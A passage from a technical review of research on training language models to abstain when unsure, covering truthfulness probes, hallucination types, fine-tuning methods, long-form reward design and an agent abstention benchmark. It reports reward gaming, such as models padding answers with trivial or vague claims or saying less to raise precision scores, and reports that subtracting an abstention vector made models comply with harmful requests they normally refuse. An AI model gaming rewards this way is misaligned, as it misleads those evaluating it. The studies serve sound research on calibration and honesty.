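matches the labels as closely as possible. Here *w* · *h* is the weighted sum of the activations, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations. The points where *w* · *h* + *b* = 0 form a flat boundary, or *hyperplane*, between predicted right and wrong answers. A simpler probe uses the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones as its direction.

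An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses this information when it answers or abstains. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Is there one direction for truth?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone, using Llama 2 7B Chat. It classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, but only 54% of answers in eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

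They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, from three other types of task. The probes' accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model. Adding more types of task generally helped, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

However, many of the wrong answers in these datasets came from GPT-4 or from the incorrect options in multiple-choice questions. The probe therefore learned to classify text supplied to the model. This may be easier than detecting the model's own errors, because an answer the model would never have given may be easy to recognize as false.

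*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) studied probes using models' own answers to seven datasets. Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA worked fairly well on the other two, but transfer between factual recall, biology and math was mostly poor. The paper notes that *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2025) also found that probes fail to generalize across question-answering datasets.

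Training on more varied data didn't solve the problem here. A probe trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. So did the best weighted combination of the other six probes' directions.

Azizian and colleagues' explanation is that each task has its own direction for correctness. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions was above 0.7. Probes transferred better between tasks with more similar directions, with a correlation of 0.59. But similarity explains only about a third of the variation in transfer, and both similarity and transfer could reflect how alike the datasets are. The experiment measured how well probes transfer and did not test trained abstention.

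"Orthogonal" is too strong a description of these results. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.2 would suggest that two tasks share part of the signal. This would also fit the results of Liu and colleagues, whose fitted probe reached 69% on new types of task and 79% when its training data included the test datasets.

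### Two kinds of hallucination

The shared part of the signal may show whether the model is recalling anything about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by dividing wrong answers into two kinds:

- An *associated hallucination* depends strongly on what the model has stored about the subject. A model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may answer that he was born there.
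- An *unassociated hallucination* hardly depends on the subject. A model with no information about someone called Brenda Johnston may answer that she was born in Portland, and might have given the same answer for another unfamiliar name.

They sorted the answers in three steps:

1. They turned facts from the database Wikidata into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and had each model complete them.
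2. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its probabilities for the next token changed.
3. They took the average change for correct answers as the cut-off. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than this and as unassociated if it was not.

Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. Associated hallucinations may therefore be more common in ordinary use than in tests with many obscure names.

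Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to how information moves through the model. Early layers gather what the model has stored about the subject, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and later layers turn it into an answer. When the subject is familiar, the last token's activations receive a lot of information specific to it, so they differ widely between questions. The average cosine similarity between these activations fell from about 0.9 in the early layers to about 0.2 by layer 25, for both correct answers and associated hallucinations.

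When the subject is unfamiliar, less information reaches the last token, and that token's activations depend mainly on the wording of the sentence. The similarity between these activations fell only to about 0.5. Unassociated hallucinations therefore form a cluster that a probe can separate from correct answers, while associated hallucinations are scattered among the correct answers. The table gives the AUROC of four signals for separating each kind of hallucination from correct answers.

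| Signal | Llama 3 8B: unassociated | Llama 3 8B: associated | Mistral 7B: unassociated | Mistral 7B: associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Page views detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes do, without using the model's activations. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be obscurity, which ConfQA also seems to have learned to use as a cue.

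### Training on each kind

Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to abstain on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The trained model abstained on 82% of new unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of associated ones. It also abstained on 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so it was no more likely to abstain on an associated hallucination than on a correct answer.

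A model trained instead on 1,000 associated hallucinations abstained on only 33% of new associated hallucinations and 23.5% of unassociated ones. The geometric account predicts this, because associated hallucinations have no common pattern that training could link to abstention.

This is the most direct evidence that an internal signal predicts transfer, because the researchers sorted the errors using the original model before they trained it. Correct answers and associated hallucinations are similar partly because the sorting method selects errors that depend on attention to the subject. But disrupting the activations at the subject's name or at the last token also strongly affected both groups, and the sorting used neither test.

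The result may not hold for every kind of training, since the experiment used short factual completions and only 1,000 examples of each kind. The last-token probe's AUROC of 0.69 suggests a weak signal that a model might learn to use with more data. For now, a developer should report abstention separately for famous and obscure subjects, because good results on obscure ones may not carry over to famous ones. Cheang and colleagues recommend external checks, such as searching for evidence, because activations alone miss many associated hallucinations.

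### GeoDe

If the internal signal is clear for some questions and ambiguous for others, a developer can train only on the clear ones. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, do this with a method called GeoDe:

1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A probe learns to predict from the activations at the end of each question whether the answer will be right.
2. For each remaining training question, the developer calculates its distance from the probe's boundary, |*w* · *h* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*.
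3. The developer keeps the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary. Questions on the "right" side keep their reference answers, and those on the "wrong" side get "I don't know".
4. Supervised fine-tuning uses only these questions.

The table gives the same kind of reliability score as the earlier retest of R-Tuning, but here "R-Tuning" means the variant that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know".

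| Model and method | TriviaQA (training dataset) | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

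With Llama, GeoDe beat R-Tuning by about five points on each new dataset, a larger margin than on TriviaQA itself. With Qwen, the gain was three points on Natural Questions and less than one on the other two.

The questions farthest from the boundary were the most useful for training. An and colleagues trained Qwen on equal-sized sets of the farthest, middle and nearest questions, and it scored 61.6, 58.4 and 58.0 respectively on Natural Questions. But the probe's predictions also determined which questions were labelled "I don't know", and near the boundary they were little better than chance. The nearest questions may therefore have been less useful because more of their labels were wrong.

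A developer can get part of the benefit without a probe. Keeping only the questions that Qwen answered correctly all ten times or wrongly all ten times gave a score of 60.0 on Natural Questions, an improvement over R-Tuning nearly half as large as GeoDe's.

GeoDe is unlikely to help much with associated hallucinations. Because their activations resemble those of correct answers, the probe would probably put many of them on the "right" side. The model would then be trained to give reference answers it doesn't know, and this kind of training encouraged guessing in ConfQA's control experiment.

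Results on unanswerable questions fit this concern. With Qwen, GeoDe abstained on 95% of questions about invented entities, compared with 78% for R-Tuning. On FalseQA, where the questions contain false premises about familiar things, both methods abstained about 68% of the time. These tests included no answerable questions for comparison, so part of the increase could come from GeoDe abstaining more on all questions.

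### What fine-tuning damages

Models often stop abstaining after they are fine-tuned for another purpose. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that fine-tuning mainly damages a model's ability to express what it knows about its own limits, while the knowledge survives. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, which made it much worse at abstaining on FalseQA, but only 60 further training updates on abstention data restored much of this ability.

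Probes trained on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions remained accurate on the fine-tuned model, which shows that its activations still differed between the two kinds of question. But the probes could be detecting a difference in the content of the questions, so the result doesn't establish that the model still has information about its own ignorance.

To repair the model, Shi and colleagues look for *honesty-critical neurons*, which matter for abstention but not much for the new task. They estimate each neuron's importance from the average squared gradient on a small set of examples, giving *s*ₕ for abstention and *s*ₜ for the task. They then rank the neurons by

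*s*ₕ log(*s*ₕ/*s*ₜ).

The method restores the original weights of the top-ranked neurons in the layers where fine-tuning changed those neurons most, and makes a small correction so that they work with the rest of the fine-tuned model.

After the repair, the gap between abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions grew on four of the five test sets. On questions about nonexistent concepts, the gap grew from 14 to 36 percentage points. Accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, from 30.7% to 30.3%. On FalseQA, the gap shrank from 23 to 18 points even though the F1 score rose from 57 to 68, so F1 alone would not have revealed the loss of selectivity.

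Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning can damage the signal itself. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on invented facts until it could reproduce them perfectly. Its abstention rate on a separate set of unverifiable questions then fell to zero. One question concerned a death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025, after the model's training data ended. Before this fine-tuning, the model said it wasn't aware of any such announcement. Afterward, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died. The correct answer is Pope Francis.

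When Shen and colleagues plotted the activations, questions about other invented facts were no longer separate from questions the model could answer. The plot shows only a few dimensions, so a probe might still have found a difference. Memorizing facts about unfamiliar names may also do more damage than ordinary fine-tuning, because it trains the model to answer confidently about names it had no information on.

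The method, also called SEAT, tries to prevent this damage. It updates only a random subset of the weights. It also copies each training example, replacing the subject's name with an invented one, and penalizes the model for responding to the copy differently than it did before training. The model therefore has to learn to apply the new fact only to the original name, and not to similar questions about other names. In the same experiment, human judges found that the SEAT model abstained appropriately on 95% of unverifiable questions, compared with 81% for the best alternative. The SEAT model still learned nearly all the new facts.

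### The abstention vector

A signal can also control whether a model abstains without indicating when it should. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for an activation direction common to three reasons for abstaining: missing evidence, unsolvable math and false premises. For each reason, they subtracted the average activation on answerable questions from the average on unanswerable ones.

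The three resulting directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.57. The single direction that best fitted all three accounted for 55% to 67% of their total squared length, depending on the model. Three unrelated directions would give 33% and three identical ones 100%, so the signals for the different reasons for abstaining overlap substantially but not completely.

The researchers then added this shared direction, the *abstention vector*, to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its response. The table gives the range of abstention rates across three models.

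| Test prompts | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable TriviaQA questions | 0% | 88–93% |
| Subjective, ambiguous or time-sensitive questions | 0–44% | 88–98% |
| Greetings and other conversation openers | 8–14% | 64–90% |

The vector transferred to every new type of prompt, but this doesn't show that it makes the model abstain when it should. The TriviaQA questions all had answers, and the researchers had selected ones on which the model didn't abstain, so every abstention on TriviaQA replaced an attempted answer. With the vector added, Llama 3.1 8B responded to the greeting "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no earlier conversation or context.

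Subtracting the vector lowered the abstention rate to between 1% and 41%, depending on the model and dataset, on unanswerable questions where the models had always abstained. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left the rate between 56% and 95%. The vector therefore causally affects abstention, but it works like changing the threshold for abstaining, which is why it transfers so widely.

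The vector may also reflect a more general tendency to withhold answers, since subtracting it made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set contained a question about something fictional or unsupported, an unsafe request, and a control for each that the model should answer.

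In six models, the directions for the two behaviors had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but a probe trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly.

Son and colleagues conclude that models first commit to declining and then, in the final layers, determine whether the reason is ignorance or safety. This would explain how one vector can trigger abstention on many kinds of prompt. But the knowledge prompts mostly concerned subjects the models had no stored information about, as in unassociated hallucinations. The shared mechanism may not help much with questions about familiar subjects, where the model's activations barely indicate that its answer is wrong.

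## From short answers to long-form writing

Most of the training described so far teaches a model to decide once per question whether to answer. A biography may contain thirty claims, and a model that can give someone's profession correctly may get their school wrong. The model therefore has to decide separately whether to state each claim, leave it out, or state it with a warning. If it answers the whole request with "I don't know", the reader doesn't learn the profession, which the model could have given correctly.

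Long answers also give a model more chances to make errors. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a ten-claim answer has no errors 60% of the time and a thirty-claim answer 21% of the time.

### Precision and coverage

*Claim-level precision* is the share of an answer's claims that are right. *Coverage* is the share of the facts needed for a good answer that are stated correctly. Suppose a good biography of a little-known chemist needs ten facts, and an untrained model makes one claim about each and gets six right. The table compares this biography with three shorter versions.

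| Version | Right | Wrong | Left out | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Half the claims cut at random | 3 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 30% |
| Doubtful claims cut | 5 | 1 | 4 | 83% | 50% |
| Only the safest claim | 1 | 0 | 9 | 100% | 10% |

The last version has perfect precision but is almost useless, so a model can look accurate just by saying less. It can also do so by padding. Adding ten obvious statements, such as "the chemist worked with chemicals," would give the first version 16 right claims out of 20, raising its precision to 80% without changing its coverage.

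The model could also keep all ten claims and flag the doubtful ones. If it flags the four claims that the third version leaves out, coverage stays at 60% and the reader gets a warning about three of the four errors.

FActScore, a common test of long answers, measures precision by splitting an answer into individual facts and checking each one against a source such as Wikipedia. Coverage is harder to measure because someone has to decide what each answer should contain. Some studies count correct claims instead, which also gives credit for padding.

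### ConfQA's long answers

ConfQA trains a model only on questions about single facts, so its long-form results are a direct test of transfer. Huang and colleagues tested the trained Llama 3.1 70B on 250 general questions from LongFact, 241 fact-seeking requests from AlpacaFact and 183 requests for biographies. They measured precision and recall, with recall comparing the number of supported claims to a target based on the typical number for that dataset. This recall counts supported claims of any kind, so it isn't the same as coverage.

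| Test | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after | Requests not answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 64.5% → 67.0% | 65.4% → 67.7% | 0.8% |
| AlpacaFact | 62.3% → 62.2% | 71.0% → 71.1% | 0.4% |
| Biography | 35.4% → 42.0% | 40.3% → 46.5% | 12.6% |

The only large gain was on biographies, where ConfQA declined about one request in eight. If the scores leave out those requests, declining them could explain nearly all of the gain. For example, if the original model got every claim wrong in the biographies ConfQA declined, dropping them would raise the original model's precision to 40.5% and its recall to 46.1%, close to ConfQA's scores. If the scores count declined requests as zero, ConfQA improved considerably on the biographies it wrote. Repeating the test and comparing the two models only on biographies both wrote would settle this.

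These tests used prompts that called for as many specific details as possible and left out the instruction to answer only when confident. ConfQA's effect on short answers was also much weaker without that instruction, so the long-form results may understate what the training can do. The original model, when given retrieved documents, scored higher than ConfQA on a combined measure of precision and recall in all three tests.

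### Error detectors trained on short answers

The internal signals that distinguish right from wrong answers also transfer imperfectly to long text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the long answers by searching the web for each detail and marking whether it found support. In the short TriviaQA answers, only the answer itself was labeled.

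On long answers from Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. More short-answer data improved the short-answer probes but didn't close the gap at any training-set size. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers trailed the short-answer probes by less than 0.05. Part of the 0.10 gap may come from the number of labels, because the researchers matched the training sets by number of answers and one long answer contains many labeled details.

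Some signals of error, such as *entropy*, also become less informative in long text. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, entropy separated right from wrong TriviaQA answers with an AUROC of 0.94, but only 0.74 for details in LongFact answers. High entropy in a trivia answer usually means that the model is unsure of the fact, but in a biography it can also mean that there are several true things to say next. Training a probe only on trivia doesn't teach it to distinguish these two causes.

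Changing the subject matter had much less effect. Linear probes trained on a mixture of long and short answers scored 0.86 on an unseen test set of long medical answers and 0.85 on LongFact.

Even the best probes, whose training also fine-tuned the model, were not accurate enough for ordinary use. They caught about 70% of invented details in long answers but wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also used probes on SimpleQA to stop a model partway through an answer and make it abstain, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. Noise in the labels probably contributes to these limits. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labeling method caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

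### Training on long answers and testing on short ones

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, tested the reverse direction for stated confidence. They trained models to write a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a paragraph about a person, place or other subject. The unit of supervision is thus the sentence. A fact-checking model scores each sentence's accuracy, *f*, from 0 to 1, and the core of the reward is the average over sentences of

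*f* ln *c* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *c*)

where *c* is the stated confidence divided by ten. The best report is *c* = *f*, so a sentence that the checker scores as half right should get a 5. This is a version of the logarithmic score, which can encourage deliberate errors when training also controls the answers. LoVeC adds a small bonus for accuracy, and the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's paragraphs stayed about the same (0.72 before training and 0.73 after).

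The training transferred well to long answers about new subjects. In tests on fixed paragraphs, the reinforcement-trained Llama had a calibration error of 0.03 on subjects from the training dataset, 0.04 on biographies and 0.06 on subjects from PopQA. With supervised training alone, the error was 0.15 on the training dataset and 0.26 on the other two. Transfer was weaker for a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on pairs of better and worse confidence scores, which had an error of 0.01 on the training dataset and 0.13 on PopQA.

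Zhang and colleagues then tested the Llama models on TriviaQA's short questions.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| LoVeC, supervised training only | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| LoVeC, preference pairs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Rewarding Doubt, trained on TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.02 |

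Training with LoVeC only on paragraphs also made the model's confidence useful on short answers. The paper describes the result as close to that of Rewarding Doubt, a reinforcement learning method for short answers, which is fair only for calibration. On ranking, LoVeC closed only a little over half of the gap between the untrained model and Rewarding Doubt. The change of format may not be the only reason for the remaining gap, because Rewarding Doubt trained on 174,000 examples and LoVeC on about 5,600.

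A model that scores each of its sentences can still give a serious error a high score. In a paragraph about the US Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, the trained model wrote that a panel of scientific advisors now evaluates expert evidence, and gave the sentence 8 out of 10. The decision gave that role to the trial judge, as the model wrote a few sentences later.

### Unfamiliar facts in the training data

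*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) suggests why short-answer data may not be enough. It argues that during fine-tuning a model learns a "blind guess" from the responses it saw to unfamiliar training questions, and falls back on that guess when a user asks about something unfamiliar.

They tested this with Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA. When they made "I don't know" the target for unfamiliar questions only, the trained model abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets to random questions, the abstention rate no longer depended on familiarity. On MMLU, they arranged the training data so that the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the trained model divided its probability about equally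 between B and C.

When long-form training includes a detailed biography of someone the model has no information about, the model learns to write detailed biographies of unfamiliar people. The obvious remedy is to remove only the facts the model hasn't learned from each training biography, but this takes much more work than replacing a short answer with "I don't know".

Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning that scores each claim separately. A true claim adds 2 points and a false one subtracts 3, so including a claim raises the expected score only when it is more than 60% likely to be true. Because the points are summed, one error doesn't cancel the credit for the rest of the answer.

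Checking every fact during training was too slow, so a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts the score, replaced the fact-checker. But a reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar facts. When the researchers trained one on answers from GPT-3.5, it scored answers on unfamiliar subjects much too high. The GPT-3.5 answers contained true facts that the reward model couldn't verify, so it learned to give credit for unfamiliar claims. They trained a second reward model on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on. Unfamiliar claims in those answers were mostly false, and this reward model didn't overestimate them.

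The model trained by reinforcement learning with the second reward model made fewer false claims about people, books and films than the supervised model, and at least as many true ones. Asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small, yellow, furry dog. The reinforcement-trained model described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets. The test and training requests were of the same kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement extends to other kinds of writing.

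### Editing training answers claim by claim

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNIT, a method that automates the rewriting for supervised training. UNIT scores the uncertainty of each claim separately. For each word in a claim, it compares the probability of the model's likely alternatives that have the same meaning with the probability of those that contradict it. Suppose a training answer gives the population of Paris as 2 million. If the model gives 30% probability to "2" and 20% to other numbers, the score for that word is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its word scores, so it is 0.4 if every other word scores 1.

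UNIT treats the most uncertain quarter of claims in the dataset as unfamiliar. One version removes these claims from the training answers. The other keeps the answers intact and lists the uncertain claims at the end.

The researchers trained models on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers in seven domains, and tested them on biographies and descriptions of things that have no Wikipedia page. Removing uncertain claims raised Llama 3.1 8B's precision from 50% to 71% on biographies and from 74% to 89% on the other descriptions. These were new tasks, so the caution transferred. But Llama's answers also became less informative. GPT-4o, told to ignore accuracy, compared them with a baseline model's answers, and Llama's informativeness score (wins plus half of ties) fell from 15.6% to 10.0% on biographies and from 18.8% to 10.5% on the other descriptions. Qwen2.5 14B, trained on the same data,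 gained only two to five points of precision, and its informativeness fell on biographies but rose on the other descriptions.

Listing uncertain claims avoided most of the loss of content, but the lists were poor guides to errors. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims the model flagged and the share of true claims it left unflagged, so guessing would score 50%. Scores were between 49% and 55% across all their models and datasets. The weakness came mainly from the uncertainty measure, not the training, because flagging claims directly by that measure, with the best possible cut-off, would have scored only 57% to 66%. A model can therefore learn to report its uncertainty and still do little to help readers find its mistakes.

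In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) edit the model's own answers instead of human-written ones, and choose what to cut by checking correctness instead of measuring uncertainty. HALT treats each factual statement or reasoning step as a unit, and either removes incorrect units or replaces them with "Unsure from Here". Developers can adjust how strict it is. Replacing them suits math and code, where later steps often depend on earlier ones.

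At its strictest setting, HALT raised the correctness of Llama 3 70B's statements and steps from 51% to 87% in biographies, math, coding and medicine, but its responses were only 53% as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning. Across four models and three settings, correctness rose by 15% on average, but lower completeness offset much of that gain, so the combined score for the two was only 4% better than the baselines'. The training data covered all four domains, so these results don't measure transfer between them.

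### Rewarding an answer only if it has no errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a single reward to the whole answer. Their *Binary RAR* ("retrieval-augmented reward") is 1 if a second model finds no contradiction between the answer and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 if it finds any. An answer that admits ignorance also earns 1.

If an answer's claims have independent probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of passing the check, the expected reward is the product of those probabilities. Adding a claim can never increase it, so the reward on its own favors saying as little as possible. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities keeps the answers informative. With a weak penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, but a penalty three times as strong prevented this.

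Qwen3-8B became much more selective after training. Its biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Cutting the same number of claims at random would have left only about four correct ones. This is much better evidence of claim-by-claim selection than ConfQA's results.

The researchers also tried a reward based on VeriScore, which measures the share of an answer's claims that have support. Precision improved almost as much, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, whereas with Binary RAR it fell only to 53.9. The model had learned to increase its VeriScore reward by making vague statements and true but irrelevant ones. Binary RAR, however, lets an invented detail pass if no retrieved document contradicts it.

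Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on real user requests, then tested it on short questions with an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. On PopQA, its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of questions, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, wrong answers fell from 50% to 28% and right answers from about 49% to 44%. Training on whole answers to varied requests can therefore teach a model to abstain selectively on short questions.

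### The cost of rewarding support alone

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured what a model loses when training rewards only accuracy. They compared several rewards using the same 4,000 training requests. *Grounding* here is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, which is much stricter than claim-level precision. To measure coverage, two language models each wrote a checklist of required and optional points for every request, and a third merged the two checklists.

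The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The first three numeric columns are averages over four tests of factual writing. "Checklist tasks" is the model's score on CL-bench, which tests whether a model can use new information in its prompt. "Creative writing" is how often a judge preferred the model's writing to a fixed competitor's.

| Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Claims per answer | Checklist tasks | Creative writing |
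|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |

When training rewarded only grounding, grounding nearly doubled, but the model covered fewer of the required points. Its win rate in creative writing also fell by almost half, even though stories need no factual support. The model had apparently learned to say less in general, and this tendency transferred to tasks where it didn't help.

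Shorter answers may also explain much of the improvement in grounding. If errors are independent, a grounding score of 0.214 with 16 claims per answer means about 91% of claims are supported. Cutting the answers to 11.7 claims without making any claim more reliable would raise grounding to about 0.32, accounting for more than half of the observed gain. This estimate is rough because the four tests differ a lot. But Wang and colleagues also report that the share of supported claims changed much less than grounding did. For the same reason, the low grounding after training on coverage alone may mostly reflect longer answers.

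The reward in the last row of the table is

0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*R*

where *G* is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, *C* is the checklist score, and *R* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. Covering all the required points brings *C* to 0.8, and optional points count only after that.

Suppose a brief answer covers one of eight required points and has a 90% chance of being fully supported, while a full answer covers all eight but has only a 40% chance. Under the grounding reward, the brief answer is worth 0.9 and the full one 0.4. Under the mixed reward, the brief answer is worth 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.49 and the full one 0.20 + 0.32 = 0.52, before any credit for relevance. The mixed reward adds its terms instead of multiplying them so that one unsupported sentence doesn't cancel the credit for coverage.

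With the mixed reward, Qwen3-4B improved on every measure in the table, although its grounding rose much less than with the grounding reward. A second model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, also improved on all the quality measures. The coverage scores somewhat favor this method because training and testing used the same kind of checklist, but the gains in creative writing don't depend on those checklists.

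When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, the share with no unsupported sentences fell from about 10% before training to less than 1% afterward, whichever reward the researchers used. Binary RAR, however, reduced the share of wrong claims in the same model's biographies from 82% to 47%. These results are compatible, because a biography in which nearly half the claims are wrong still fails a test that allows no errors. A developer who measured only error-free answers could therefore miss a large improvement.

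### What to expect from short-answer data alone

A model trained only on short answers is likely to decline some requests about obscure subjects, as ConfQA did with biographies. There is little evidence that, when it does answer, it will also leave out individual claims it is likely to get wrong. Models did this most clearly when their training included long answers they had written themselves, as with Binary RAR and the method of Kang and colleagues.

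Short-answer training may still be useful for checking long drafts in a separate step. The developer could split a draft into claims, turn each claim into a question, and remove the claims whose questions the model declines to answer. This applies the trained behavior in the format where it works best, but it requires many more model calls, and none of these studies tests the method with an abstention-trained model.

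If the budget allows some long-form training data, the developer can combine it with the short answers. Obeso and colleagues got their best overall results from probes trained on both. They also found that a probe for one model worked about as well when trained on text from another model, so developers of error detectors can reuse labeled text across models. Abstention targets are harder to reuse because they depend on which questions each model can answer correctly.

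Later training can also weaken the behavior. In the UNIT experiments, increasing the amount of unedited human-written text lowered Llama's precision on biographies from 57% to 50%. Developers should therefore repeat the long-form test after any further fine-tuning on detailed answers.

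## From questions to agents that act and search

Training on single questions gives a model no practice at deciding when to stop partway through a task, or when to search for a missing fact instead of abstaining. An agent works through a series of tool calls, and the reason to stop may appear only after it has done something it can't undo, such as canceling a flight before checking that a replacement exists.

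### One task, up to the point of stopping

In one *AgentAbstain* task, a user asks for a briefing on proposed privacy legislation. The user believes a certain slide file is the approved 2024 draft and asks the agent to confirm this before writing the briefing.

1. The agent opens the file. Its metadata gives the version as 2024, as the user expected.
2. The agent looks up the approved version in a registry of reports, which gives 2025.
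3. The agent should now stop, explain the conflict and ask the user what to do.
4. If it continues, it writes a briefing that may present the wrong version as the approved one.

The request doesn't reveal that the sources conflict, so a model that has learned to recognize unanswerable questions by their wording would have no cue to stop. The benchmark pairs each such task with one in which the sources agree and the agent should complete the task.

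### AgentAbstain's scenarios and scores

The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the environment. A program checks whether the agent took the action it should have withheld, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message declines the task or asks for clarification. The agent must pass both checks on tasks that change something, such as sending an email, but only the second on tasks that just ask for information.

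*Paired accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that acts at random scores at most 25%. The table gives the average over 17 models for each scenario, calculated from the published scores.

| Scenario | When the problem appears | Average paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The request omits a necessary detail | Before acting | 51% |
| The requested action is ambiguous | Before acting | 39% |
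| The user's conditions contradict each other | Before acting | 33% |
| The action has high stakes | Before acting | 36% |
| The agent lacks a necessary tool | Before acting | 67% |
| An essential tool fails | During the task | 56% |
| Sources give conflicting evidence | During the task | 28% |
| A risk emerges | During the task | 55% |

Problems that appeared during the task were not consistently harder. Models did best when a tool was missing or broken and worst when two pieces of information conflicted. The next table gives results for ten of the models. The last column counts only pairs in which the model succeeded on the task it should complete, which partly separates abstention from general ability.

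| Model | Paired accuracy | Abstained correctly, if it could do the paired task |
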